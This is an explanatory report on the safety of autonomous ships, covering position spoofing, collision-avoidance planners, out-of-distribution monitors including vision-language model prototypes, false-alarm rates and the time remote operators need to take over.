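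The ship can catch the error by comparing the satellite position with independent measurements, such as water depth, radar distances to the shore or the buoys in view. Kiefer and colleagues report on a competition for software that matches buoys in a camera image to those on the chart. The winning entry found 69% of the visible buoys, and 92% of its detections were correct. The second-placed entry found 76% but made more false detections. This is good enough to be useful in a channel with many buoys, but because the software misses about a quarter or more of them, a single missing buoy is weak evidence of a wrong position. Some entries also used the charted distance and bearing of each buoy to decide where in the image to look. On a ship, these would be calculated from the ship's own position, so a spoofed position could cause errors in the check as well.

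Satellite interference can also corrupt the positions that other ships broadcast over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), because these normally come from each ship's satellite receiver. AIS receivers have no built-in way to confirm that a message is genuine. The simpler AIS sets on some small boats may transmit only every 30 seconds, during which a boat at 25 knots travels almost 390 metres.

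When interpreting sensor data, the software has to handle disagreements between AIS and radar. An AIS message with no matching radar echo may describe a ship that doesn't exist, or a plastic boat whose echo is too weak to detect. Software that accepts every AIS message can be made to swerve for a ship that isn't there, but requiring a radar echo may cause it to ignore the plastic boat. If the position in an AIS message is wrong by 500 metres, the software may treat one ship as two and plan a course between them.

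### Ships that don't do what the planner expects

Collision-avoidance software has to predict where other ships will be. The simplest prediction is that they will keep their course and speed, as the formula for the closest point of approach assumes. At long range, small changes in either can cause significant errors. If another ship has four miles to travel before it passes, a five-degree change of course puts it about a third of a mile from where the software expected it. A planned passing distance of half a mile could shrink to less than 0.2 miles.

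Some planners also assume that other ships will follow the COLREGs. The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) warned that compliance "cannot be assumed or guaranteed" after investigating a collision between a tanker and a fishing vessel. The tanker should have given way, but its officers expected the fishing vessel to turn, as others had done before. MAIB also found that watchkeepers on two cargo ships had misapplied the rules and accepted passing distances that were too small, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision* (2026).

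An autonomous ship is in an awkward position when it is the stand-on vessel, which should at first keep its course. Suppose it meets another ship at a right angle, both at 12 knots and on course to collide. They close at 17 knots, so about seven minutes remain when they are two miles apart, and three and a half at one mile. If the autonomous ship's planner keeps predicting that the other ship will turn because the rules require it, time passes and new measurements don't change the plan. If the autonomous ship turns early to be safe, the other ship may finally turn at the same moment, and the two manoeuvres may cancel out.

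Encounters among several ships can be harder still, because the steering rules set out duties between two vessels. If one ship approaches from starboard and another from port, both on collision courses, the autonomous ship has to give way to the first, normally by turning to starboard or slowing down. Towards the second it is the stand-on vessel and should keep its course and speed, which it cannot do while giving way. An experienced officer would probably act early, before the duty to stand on applies, or call one of the ships on the radio. Planning software commonly gives each breach of a rule a penalty and picks the course with the lowest total, so the outcome depends on weights that people chose beforehand. An encounter among five ships also involves ten pairs, and the other four ships may be adjusting to each other in ways the planner has no data on.

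*The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025), a case study of companies working with small uncrewed vessels, describes a simple and common planning method called the artificial potential field. The method treats the destination as attracting the vessel and obstacles as repelling it, and the vessel moves in the direction of the combined force. The study lists three persistent problems: destinations that the vessel cannot reach, places where it gets trapped, and oscillation.

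A simple calculation shows why a vessel can get trapped by obstacles or fail to reach a destination close to one. Suppose the destination pulls the vessel with a constant force of 1 and an obstacle *d* metres away pushes it back with a force of (100/*d*)². If the obstacle is directly ahead, the forces cancel at 100 metres and the vessel stops. A slight sideways nudge is enough to send it round a single buoy, but a curved row of moored boats pushes it back towards the middle from both sides and keeps it there. The vessel also cannot reach a destination 80 metres in front of a pier, because it stops 100 metres from the pier. In a narrow channel, the vessel can oscillate if it responds late to the push from one bank, overshoots the middle and is then pushed back by the other bank.

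The same study found that planners treated every detected object as impassable, even floating branches that experienced operators knew the vessel could pass through slowly. On a river, this error may only cause a delay. With the divers' boat, the system makes the opposite error and treats unsafe water as passable.

Learned planners fail less visibly. In reinforcement learning, a simulator runs the software through thousands of encounters, rewarding it for making progress and penalising it for collisions and breaches of the rules. The software adjusts its neural network to collect more reward. Nobody writes down what it should do in each situation, so it has to extrapolate when an encounter is unlike the simulated ones. Suppose the network has input slots for the three nearest ships, and every simulated ship kept its course. In a crowded strait, the network receives no data about the fourth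 ship, and a fishing boat circling its nets is unlike anything in training. The network still produces a rudder command, which may look the same as one it produced in training.

A low collision rate in simulation is weaker evidence of safety than it seems if the same program generated both the training and test encounters. It shows that the software can handle the kind of traffic that program generates. Engineers also use a harder test, in which another program searches simulations for encounters where the software fails.

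### Manoeuvres that the ship can't carry out

The planner relies on a mathematical model of how the ship responds to its rudder and engine. Engineers fit the model to a particular range of speeds, loads and weather. Outside that range, the planner may choose a correct course that the ship cannot follow.

Loading is a simple example. A ship might weigh 12,000 tonnes when lightly loaded and 18,000 tonnes when full. If its engine and the water together slow it with a constant force of 300 kilonewtons, its stopping distance is *mv*²/2*F*, where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed and *F* the force. From 12 knots, the light ship stops in about 760 metres and the full one in about 1,140. A planner that used the light ship's model when the ship was full would start to brake about 380 metres too late. The table of limits for the voyage into fog had no row for loading, so the planner could make this error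 while the ship was within every written limit.

Wind force grows with the square of wind speed. The example ship had a wind limit of 14 m/s. At 17 m/s, the sideways force is 47% greater than at that limit, so a thruster that could only just hold the ship at 14 m/s is now too weak.

Slowing down, the mildest fallback in open water, makes a ship harder to keep on track in a current. In a two-knot current from the side, a ship moving at 8 knots through the water has to point about 14 degrees into the current to stay on its track. At 3 knots it has to point 42 degrees and takes up far more of the channel's width. If the software leaves the current out of its model, the ship will, uncorrected, drift more than 600 metres sideways in ten minutes. Continuous position measurements normally let the software correct the error, but only after the drift has begun, and a harbour entrance may not have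 room for that drift.

### What has gone wrong at sea

Most publicly reported incidents from 2021 to 2026 involve small uncrewed craft. The clearest mechanical failures were on the Mayflower, where generator and charging faults ended one Atlantic crossing and interrupted another. Its navigation software is not known to have contributed to these faults.

The best-documented collision occurred on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024, when a motor yacht ran over a 16-foot uncrewed vessel that was collecting water samples for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The $186,000 vessel was a total loss, and it caused about $100,000 of damage when it became entangled in one of the yacht's propeller units (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the vessel was hard to detect and that nobody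 was monitoring it properly (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The board issued six recommendations, partly because no standard covers how visible such a vessel must be or how it should avoid collisions. The finding on monitoring points to a failure by the people responsible for the vessel more than by its software.

In a similar accident on 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and the uncrewed survey vessel X-18 collided in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, in the North Sea off Lowestoft. Riviera (2025) reports that the survey company XOcean operated X-18 and that Iceni Legend has a top speed of 32 knots, at which it would cover a mile in under two minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) listed the case among its current investigations in late 2025, when the cause was still undetermined.

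*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for seafarers, may describe the same accident, but it does not name the vessels. The crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the low uncrewed craft ahead, which sank immediately after the collision. The glare impaired human lookouts, not image-recognition software. CHIRP attributes the collision mainly to the crewed vessel's bridge team, who seem to have relied on their eyes and made little use of radar and AIS. Its account does not establish whether the uncrewed vessel or its operators detected the approaching boat and tried to get clear.

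In another CHIRP case, described in SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report*, managers under commercial pressure extended an uncrewed survey vessel's mission, although the marine team had raised concerns about the weather. The vessel went beyond its planned limits and capsized on the way home. People knew about the limit and overrode it, so a better-written operational envelope would not have prevented the capsize. In CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV)*, an uncrewed vessel and its support boat left a fuelling jetty just as many yachts entered the harbour, and neither had room to manoeuvre. A crewed boat would also have been hemmed in, so this problem too was at least partly one of planning.

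Software seems to have played a more direct part in two US Navy test accidents that came to light in 2025. In a test off California, an autonomous boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second autonomous boat struck its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and he was rescued. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, includes no official finding on either accident. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed a mixture of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another company.

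If that account is right, the fault lay in how two pieces of software interacted, not in interpreting an unfamiliar scene. The account doesn't explain why the second boat failed to avoid the first. The second boat's sensors may have missed the stationary boat, its planner may have predicted that the boat would move away, or a person may have switched off collision avoidance for the test. The published videos show the impact but not the reason for this failure.

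No public investigation has traced any of these incidents to navigation software misjudging conditions it was not built or trained for. This is weak evidence that such misjudgements are rare, because few autonomous cargo ships are in service, they mostly sail short or familiar routes, and many still have people on the bridge. When an officer takes the controls in time, there is no accident to investigate, and the software's error may appear only in the company's own logs.

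## Detecting that conditions are unfamiliar

Chapter 8 of IMO's MASS Code calls for each autonomous or remotely operated system to be able to detect whether it is within its design domain, the range of conditions engineers designed it for. For wind or visibility, the system can compare a measurement with a set limit. No such limit exists for a scene unlike anything in a camera system's training data, so engineers have to build a monitor that estimates how unusual the scene is. Researchers have built a few such monitors for vessels but have tested them mostly in simulation or on small sets of images.

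### Comparing measurements with limits

Even a simple check on a measured limit requires design decisions. The ship in the fog example had a wind limit of 14 m/s. If the wind gusts between 13 and 15 m/s, a check on every reading would switch the alarm on and off repeatedly. Averaging the readings avoids this but causes a delay. If the wind jumps from 8 to 18 m/s, a ten-minute average passes 14 m/s only after six minutes. Designers can also set the alarm to switch off at a lower wind speed than the one that triggers it, such as 12 m/s.

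Warning that a system is about to leave its domain requires a forecast. The simplest method is to extend the recent trend. For example, if visibility has fallen from four miles to three in ten minutes, at that rate it will reach the two-mile limit in another ten. However, a visibility sensor measures only the air around the ship, so the ship can reach a dense fog bank a mile ahead before the readings begin to fall.

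Checking some limits also depends on the software they are meant to protect. The example ship could handle up to ten other ships within six miles, and its own navigation system counts them. If there are twelve ships and the system misses three, it counts nine and the check passes.

Even so, people can easily inspect and test these checks. When an alarm sounds, the operator knows which limit the ship has crossed and by how much. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs rarely gives such a clear reason.

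### Scoring how unusual an input is

The divers' flag in the earlier example did not cross any limit. To detect such a case, a monitor needs a record of normal operation, a score for how much a new input differs from that record, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm.

The easiest score to obtain is the image-recognition network's own confidence, but a typical network has to divide 100% among the categories it knows. If those are boats, buoys and swimmers, it might be 97% confident that a floating container is a boat. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) review this method and others in *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*. Some of the other methods measure the distance between a new input and the training examples. Others train a second network to reproduce normal inputs and check how badly it reproduces the new one.

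These scores measure how unfamiliar conditions are, not how dangerous they are. A sailing ship dressed in flags for a festival may be unusual but harmless, while thick fog may be dangerous but score as normal because the training data contained plenty of it. An alarm therefore means that the software's output may be unreliable, and someone still has to find out whether there is any danger.

### A digital twin that looks a minute ahead

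A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a real machine and receives data from it. Isaku and colleagues built one called ODDIT, which monitors how a vessel moves. Once a second it takes in the vessel's motion, such as forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and its control data, such as rudder angle and propeller speed. It then works as follows:

1. A recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, uses the last 60 seconds of data to predict the vessel's motion over the next 60.
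2. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, tries to reconstruct the predicted motion. Its training data came only from normal operation, so it should reconstruct normal motion well and unusual motion badly.
3. The score is the reconstruction error, √Σ(*s* − *y*)², where *s* stands for the predicted values and *y* for the reconstructed ones.
4. The method classes the motion as out-of-distribution if the score exceeds *μ* + 3*σ*, where *μ* is the mean error on the training data and *σ* its standard deviation.

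If the errors in training averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, the threshold would be 0.11, three standard deviations above the average. Isaku and colleagues say they chose their threshold to miss fewer unusual states, accepting slightly more false alarms. This seems backwards, because a threshold that high mainly keeps false alarms down. If the errors followed a bell curve, only about 0.13% of normal readings would exceed it.

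All the data came from simulations of five vessels: a 160-metre cargo ship, a 175-metre container ship, a small uncrewed surface vessel and two underwater vehicles. In the position tests, the researchers simulated 30 routes for each of four vessels. They trained the networks on 20 routes and added random errors to the vessel's position for two minutes on each of the other ten. In the steering tests, the two ships and one underwater vehicle zigzagged at normal rudder angles of 10 to 30 degrees, except for two minutes at 40 to 50 degrees to imitate a steering fault. In a third set of tests, on the three vessels whose simulations included currents, the researchers raised the current from 0.5 to 0.65 m/s for two minutes.

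The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen unusual moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which would be 50% if the scores were random. It was between 94% and almost 100% with position errors, and at least 99.9% with the stronger current.

A more practical measure is how many normal moments the method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones. In the current tests this was at most 0.3%. With position errors it was between 0.7% and 6% for the three smaller vessels, and between 8% and 17% for the cargo ship. The steering tests produced the worst results:

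| Vessel | Normal rudder 10° | 15° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship, 160 m | 8% | 1% | 12% | 35% |
| Container ship, 175 m | 16% | 21% | 11% | 32% |
| Underwater vehicle, 1.6 m | 29% | 11% | 2% | 7% |

The method wrongly flagged about a third of normal moments when the large ships were already turning hard. Isaku and colleagues explain that a sharp but normal turn resembles a fault. They are less sure why results for the small underwater vehicle were worst at 10 degrees, but suggest that the causes may be its quick, erratic turns and training data that mostly covered larger angles. A change in current was much easier to detect because it altered several of the vessel's movements at once.

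These percentages don't show how many alarms a crew would hear, because the researchers found the 95% point afterwards from the test data, whereas a ship would have to use a threshold fixed in advance, such as *μ* + 3*σ*. They also compared the autoencoder with two simpler scores based on the difference between the predicted and the actual motion. The autoencoder did better in most cases, but one of the simpler scores matched it in the current tests, and each simpler score beat it once on the 1.6-metre vehicle. The simpler scores can be calculated only once the actual motion is known, so they don't provide the minute's lead.

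That lead time may be shorter than it sounds. A sudden current does not show up in the data from the minute before, so the twin can predict its effects only once it has begun to affect the ship. The twin could give more warning of a problem that builds up gradually, but neither measure in the study shows how many seconds of warning are gained.

ODDIT also needs training data that covers the ship's whole normal range. If the data contained only gentle turns, a hard turn to avoid a collision could set off an alarm just when the operator has the least time to deal with it. The twin receives data only about the vessel's own movements and controls, which would be normal as the ship passed the divers' flag, so the twin would not react to the flag.

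### Describing a scene in words

A system that monitors scenes has to work from images. The prototype by Christensen and colleagues uses vision-language models, AI models that are trained on very large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. One part of the prototype detects unusual scenes, and a slower part chooses a manoeuvre.

For detection, a model first describes the camera image in a single sentence, with instructions to concentrate on objects and hazards that matter for navigation. A second model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system compares this embedding with those of 1,000 ordinary maritime images that it has stored. Its score is

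*s* = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any stored embedding),

where the cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and lower the more they differ. A scene that closely resembles even one stored image therefore gets a low score.

The researchers scored each stored image against the other 999 and set the threshold at 0.2375, a value that 95% of the scores did not exceed. This method accepts a false alarm rate of about 5%. In a test on 100 other ordinary images, the monitor wrongly flagged about 4%. It flagged all ten unusual scenes, which the researchers had made by editing ordinary images to show things like a burning dock, sheets of ice or floating containers.

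Detecting all ten scenes is encouraging, but ten are too few to estimate the true detection rate precisely. A monitor that detects only three-quarters of such scenes would still detect all ten about 6% of the time. The edited scenes were also conspicuous, and the monitor could miss subtler ones. If the one-sentence description leaves out a small flag, the embedding cannot reflect it, so the monitor cannot distinguish the boat from any other at anchor.

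The monitor processed an image every one or two seconds, which is fast enough for a ship, but it used models running in a data centre. A ship that lost its data link would lose this monitor and its remote operator at the same time. Christensen and colleagues suggest testing smaller models that could run on board.

### Choosing a manoeuvre while the operator takes over

After an alarm, the prototype has to keep the vessel safe until a person takes control. It takes one image from the forward camera and marks the water in it. It then draws straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that come within 40 pixels of anything other than water. It keeps up to 15 well-spaced paths and numbers them on the image.

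A vision-language model receives this image and returns a short description of the hazard, what it implies, a recommended action and the number of one path, or zero to hold position. The system also holds position if the model takes too long, returns an unusable answer or has no safe path to choose from. Otherwise the vessel follows the chosen path at one knot. The model chooses only once, so the path doesn't change if the hazard moves. The model never alters the voyage plan, because the 2024 draft of the MASS Code required human approval for that.

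The researchers tested about 20 models and settings on 40 harbour scenes. Ten scenes showed a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as "keep out". An image-editing model added the fires and signs. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for understanding by comparing it with a description written by people. Half of the score depended on recognising the hazard.

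| Model | Understanding | Time per answer | Distance covered at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 5.7 s | 35 m |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.83 | 7.1 s | 44 m |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.87 | 30 s | 185 m |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.87 | 59 s | 365 m |

The last column is a calculation for a cargo ship and does not come from the study, which assumed that the vessel started from rest. Waiting ten times as long improved the score only slightly, so the faster models look more suitable. The AI judge was a version of GPT-5 and may have favoured models from the same company. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be faster and better.

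Scores varied widely between hazards, which the averages do not show. The lowest-scoring quarter of all answers in the test included 64% of those about the diver's flag and 1% of those about fires. The models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or marker. Even then, some recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which is sensible almost anywhere. An operator reading this advice could easily assume that the system had understood the scene.

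### Comparison with human judgement

A correct description doesn't guarantee a good manoeuvre. For each scene, at least 11 people marked which of the numbered options they found acceptable and which one was best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them had marked it. Because people sometimes disagreed about the best option, up to three could count as best.

The most successful setting, a version of GPT-5 that took about 16 seconds, chose an acceptable option in 27 of the 40 scenes and a best one in 19. Its choice in each scene was the majority of three attempts. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 18 scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 20. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of acceptable choices is 52% to 80% for the model and 31% to 60% for holding position. The researchers picked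 this setting because it did best on these same scenes, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

In the other 13 scenes, fewer than 60% of the human raters accepted the model's choice. Some of these errors came from misreading the scene. In others, the model described the hazard correctly but chose a path that did not match its description.

For the ten fire scenes, the researchers measured the result more directly by simulating each chosen path and calculating how the distance to the fire changed. After 60 seconds the vessel was 3.5 metres further away on average, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further. Keeping course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. These distances are small because the vessel moves at one knot. A loaded cargo ship at 12 knots would need hundreds of metres just to slow down, so its system would have to recognise the fire much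 earlier.

### The harbour trial

Christensen and colleagues then ran the system five times on milliAmpere, a five-metre research vessel, in a sheltered harbour basin in Norway, with a diver's flag mounted on a blue buoy. In each run, the vessel began a manoeuvre, then a participant in a remote operations centre took over with a joystick and steered it to the nearest dock without a collision. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the model recognised the flag, inferred that there might be divers and chose a path that kept well clear.

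The trial did not test detection, because a researcher raised the alarm by hand each time. The slower model used in these runs took about 30 seconds to choose a path. The participants knew that an anomaly was coming and that they would have to take control. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely.

Participants found the model's explanation too long to read in the moment and wanted a few words next to the hazard in the camera image. They often overlooked the time and place of the detection, which appeared on a separate map. Nobody tested whether shorter text would have helped.

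The way the joystick takes over also matters. At first the software keeps its full effect on the thrusters and the joystick gets half of its own. Over a set transition time, the software's share falls to zero and the joystick's rises to full. If *α* runs from 0 to 1 during the transition, the combined command is

(1 − *α*) × software + (0.5 + 0.5*α*) × joystick.

If the operator and the software push equally hard in opposite directions, the operator's command outweighs the software's only when *α* passes one-third. The operator can intervene immediately but can't overrule the software until then. This delay hardly matters on a small boat moving at one knot if the transition is short, but a cargo ship would need a different design to meet the adopted Code's provision that an override take effect at once.

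### Unusual behaviour by other ships

Christensen and colleagues note that most research on unusual events at sea is done for traffic surveillance and examines ships' tracks in AIS data. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) reports that there are more than a million ships to follow, too many for people to check for suspicious movements by hand. Some detection programs look for a single odd data point, such as an impossible jump in position. Others look for a series of points that are odd only together, as when a cargo ship starts to circle.

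*Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) argues that rarity alone is a poor definition of an anomaly. It builds on an older list of five kinds of anomaly: leaving the usual route, unexpected AIS activity, an unexpected port call, a close approach to another vessel, and entering a restricted or abnormal area. It defines each kind with equations and applies them to public AIS data. Definitions like these can give the operator a reason for an alarm but, like written limits, they cover only the kinds of behaviour that someone has thought of.

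An autonomous ship could use such a program to detect when its predictions may be unreliable. If a fishing boat ahead is moving erratically, for instance, the planner could allow it more room. The program would not help with a small boat that carries no AIS.

A different method looks for new patterns in a vessel's own data. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes SubCMedians, which sorts unlabelled data into operating states such as "manual" or "autonomous". When it finds a pattern that fits no known state, it updates its library of states. This should reduce repeated alarms about harmless new patterns. But a slowly developing fault could enter the library as a normal state, so a person should probably approve each addition.

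### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a monitor makes one check a minute. It gives a false alarm on 0.1% of checks in normal conditions and detects 95% of real events, which occur once every 30 days. These figures are assumptions, but the false-alarm rate is lower than in most of the experiments above.

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the monitor raises about 43 false alarms for the one real event. The share of alarms that are real is

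0.95 / (0.95 + 43.2) ≈ 2%.

The monitor is right in 99.9% of normal checks, but about 98 of every 100 alarms are false because normal minutes far outnumber real events. At the 4% false-alarm rate that Christensen and colleagues measured, it would raise one false alarm every 25 minutes.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more events. The table gives an example, again with assumed rates and one real event in 30 days.

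| False alarms per check | Events detected | False alarms in 30 days | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 432 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 43 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 4 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 50% | 0.4 | 54% |

On one ship, 43 false alarms a month are not much work. At two minutes each, they take the operator about an hour and a half to check, which is little effort for preventing a serious accident. The greater danger is that the operator gets used to finding nothing. People respond more slowly, or not at all, to alarms that are usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If the operator came to ignore half of the alarms, the ship would in effect have a detection rate of about 48%. The stricter setting in the third row misses more but gives only four false alarms a month, so it would then protect the ship better as long as the operator responded to every alarm.

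A centre that supervises 20 such ships would receive a false alarm about every 50 minutes. If each alarm automatically sent the ship into a fallback state, every ship would slow down or stop for no reason more than once a day, perhaps in a traffic lane.

Designers could require three alarms in a row before the system calls the operator. This would filter out brief, random errors, but an odd-looking pier can stay in view for several minutes and trigger an alarm at every check. Waiting for the third check also delays the call by two minutes, during which a ship at 12 knots travels 0.4 nautical miles.

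A slower model could also check each alarm before a person hears it. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about four false alarms a month would remain, and 17% of alarms would be real. Overall detection would fall from 95% to about 86%. The gain would be smaller if both models made the same mistakes, which is likely when they use the same camera image. Radar or a thermal camera would provide a more independent check.

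### What a missed detection costs

If the monitor misses an event, the navigation system continues as normal. Suppose the divers' boat is two miles ahead of a ship travelling at 12 knots. An alarm at that distance gives the operator up to ten minutes to check the camera picture and change course. Without an alarm, the ship keeps to its planned passing distance, and the divers' safety depends on someone happening to look at the right screen, which is less likely if the operator trusts the monitor.

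If each ship meets one unfamiliar situation a month and detects 95% of them, a single ship would miss one about every 20 months, and a fleet of 20 would miss about one a month. Many of these misses would end harmlessly because the planner happened to leave enough room or because nobody was in the water.

A company can count a monitor's false alarms, and its operators will complain about them, but it usually learns that the monitor missed an event only if someone noticed the hazard or an accident followed. It may therefore raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms without knowing how many more events the monitor will miss.

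## The handover step by step and the time it needs

When a monitor raises an alarm, a person has to notice it, understand the situation and act before the ship runs out of room to maneuver. A similar handover happens on conventional ships when a junior officer calls the captain to the bridge. The junior officer can explain the problem and keeps control of the ship until the captain takes over. On an autonomous ship with an empty bridge, software has to do both.

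### From the alarm to the turn

Suppose a container ship is crossing a fishing ground at night with nobody on the bridge and the duty officer resting in a cabin. Another ship approaches from ahead, and with fishing boats on both sides, the planner cannot find a safe course. The navigation system detects that the encounter is outside its design domain and alerts the officer. The officer has to wake up, read the message, get to the bridge, and work out which vessels matter, where they are heading and how much room there is. The officer then chooses a manoeuvre and enters the command. The rudder moves within seconds, but a loaded ship takes longer to change direction.

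The German research project B ZERO planned such handovers for a ship that could navigate by itself for up to eight hours. Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz (2021), in *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, describe what should happen when the ship leaves its design domain unexpectedly:

1. A mobile device calls the officer to the bridge and gives the reason.
2. The bridge display shows whether the software is within its design domain, whether it is still navigating, and what the current situation is.
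3. The officer logs in to confirm their identity and takes over the watch.
4. The display adds details, such as the distance to the ship on a collision course, the predicted closest approach and the room available to turn.
5. The software proposes one or more manoeuvres. The officer accepts one, changes it or steers by hand.

The officer takes the watch before seeing most of the details. Hochgeschurz and colleagues chose this order so that the officer can react quickly, but it makes the officer responsible before they know much about the situation.

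An expected handover can follow a less hurried sequence. If the ship needs a person in shallow water, for example, the officer knows this from the voyage plan and can come to the bridge early. The officer first checks whether the software is in the middle of a manoeuvre and, if so, postpones the handover. The display then shows, in turn, the master's orders, the state of the bridge equipment and engine, the traffic and the checklists. After that, the officer takes the watch.

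The software should also make sure the officer is fit to take over. On a conventional ship, the officer going off watch judges this in person, and the project had not yet decided how software could do it.

These sequences come from interviews with four experienced officers and workshops with the system's developers. The researchers had planned to observe real handovers at sea and in a simulator, but the pandemic prevented this. Their work therefore gives a sensible order for the steps but doesn't show how long each one takes.

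### Time available and time required

Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, argue that the interface must allow a person enough time to understand the situation and take the right action. For two ships on a collision course, this requirement can be written as

(*D* − *d*) / *v* > *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄.

The time budget is the time between the alarm and the last moment at which action still works. It equals (*D* − *d*)/*v*, where *D* is the distance between the ships when the alarm sounds, *d* is the distance at which the turn must begin at the latest, and *v* is the speed at which the ships close. Within this time, the operator must notice the alarm, understand the situation, decide and enter the command. Late detection shortens the budget by making *D* smaller, and a ship that responds slowly shortens it by needing a larger *d*.

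Suppose two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, so that they close at 30 knots. If the alarm sounds when they are three nautical miles apart, they will meet in six minutes. If the turn must begin when they are one nautical mile apart, the operator has four minutes. The table compares two remote operators, again with assumed values.

| Step | Already watching this ship | Busy with another ship |
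|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm and opening the right display | 10 s | 60 s |
| Understanding the situation | 60 s | 150 s |
| Deciding | 30 s | 30 s |
| Entering the command | 10 s | 10 s |
| Total | 1 min 50 s | 4 min 10 s |

The first operator has more than two minutes to spare, and the second is ten seconds late. A delay of ten seconds may not matter much, but a delay of a minute does. Assume that the ship's heading starts to change 20 seconds after the command, that the ship then turns 30 degrees at 30 degrees a minute, and that the other ship holds its course. If the turn begins at one mile, the ships' centres pass about 280 metres apart. If it begins a minute later, at half a mile, they pass about 50 metres apart, which leaves very little water between two 130-metre ships. A harder turn would increase both distances.

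Warning operators earlier helps more than having them respond faster. At this closing speed, an alarm at five miles would give either operator eight minutes, while one at a mile and a half would leave only one minute, too little even for the operator who was already watching.

The person's side of the inequality has to cover slow responses as well as typical ones. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, calls the limit the "maximum response time" and asks whether it should be six seconds or six minutes. He says it depends on how complex the situation is and how closely the operator has been following it. An officer on the bridge who has watched an encounter develop may be ready within seconds, but an operator who has been busy with another ship probably needs minutes.

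MUNIN, a European research project that began in 2013, envisaged one operator for six ships on the open ocean, fewer ships in complex waters and probably only one ship during mooring. Porathe suggests giving operators "readiness levels", each with its own maximum response time, and scheduling different levels over a shift. The navigation system would have access to the operator's current level and could adapt to it. If the operator might need five minutes to respond, for instance, the system could alert them earlier or slow the ship before the situation became urgent.

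### How long captains say they need

The best available estimates of takeover time for an officer who is away from the bridge come from conventional ships. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 master mariners, who are licensed to command large merchant ships, about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The researchers reasoned that a ship is already autonomous from the captain's point of view, because it runs without the captain until someone calls. Thirty-eight of the captains had received emergency calls, an average of about 11 each over their careers.

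The times in the table run from the call until the captain had reached the bridge and understood the situation well enough to decide.

| Type of call | Average time needed | Average time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 min | not reported |
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 min | not reported |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

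On average, the captains had five minutes to spare even in the most stressful cases, but slower captains could still run out of time. The longest estimate for an emergency was ten minutes, which is more than the average time available in those cases. Nine of the 47 captains estimated they would need five minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots covers a mile and a half. In the head-on example, a captain who took that long would be ready to decide when the ships were half a mile apart.

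The correlation between a captain's experience and the estimated time was practically zero (−0.007). Experience may still matter in a handover, because everyone in the survey was a qualified master and the question was about speed, not whether the decision was right. The survey also did not include newer seafarers on automated ships, who Fujimoto, Hirono and Adhita (2025) suggest may have less skill and experience than traditional seafarers.

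The study was also meant to examine traffic, weather and fatigue, but it gives no response times for different conditions. It therefore remains unknown whether captains need longer in fog or in a crowded strait. Traffic and weather appear only as reasons for calls. Collision threats were the most common trigger for emergency calls, at 44%, followed by technical faults at 25%, heavy traffic at 21% and bad weather at 14%.

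Wróbel and colleagues conclude that captains take about the same time however urgent the call is, presumably because they learn how urgent it is only when they reach the bridge. The figures support this less well than Wróbel and colleagues suggest. The 3.2 and 3.1 minutes are both for emergencies or stressful calls, and the captains' general estimates were twice as long for routine calls as for emergencies, so captains apparently hurry when they know a call is urgent.

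In the most stressful cases, the captains also found the officer's briefing more effective than the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment. Of 37 captains, 27 rated the briefing effective and one rated it ineffective, while the figures for the equipment were 18 and 11. This is a bad sign for handovers from software, because a captain arriving on an empty bridge has only the equipment to rely on. Newer displays may do better, but they would have to replace a colleague who can answer questions.

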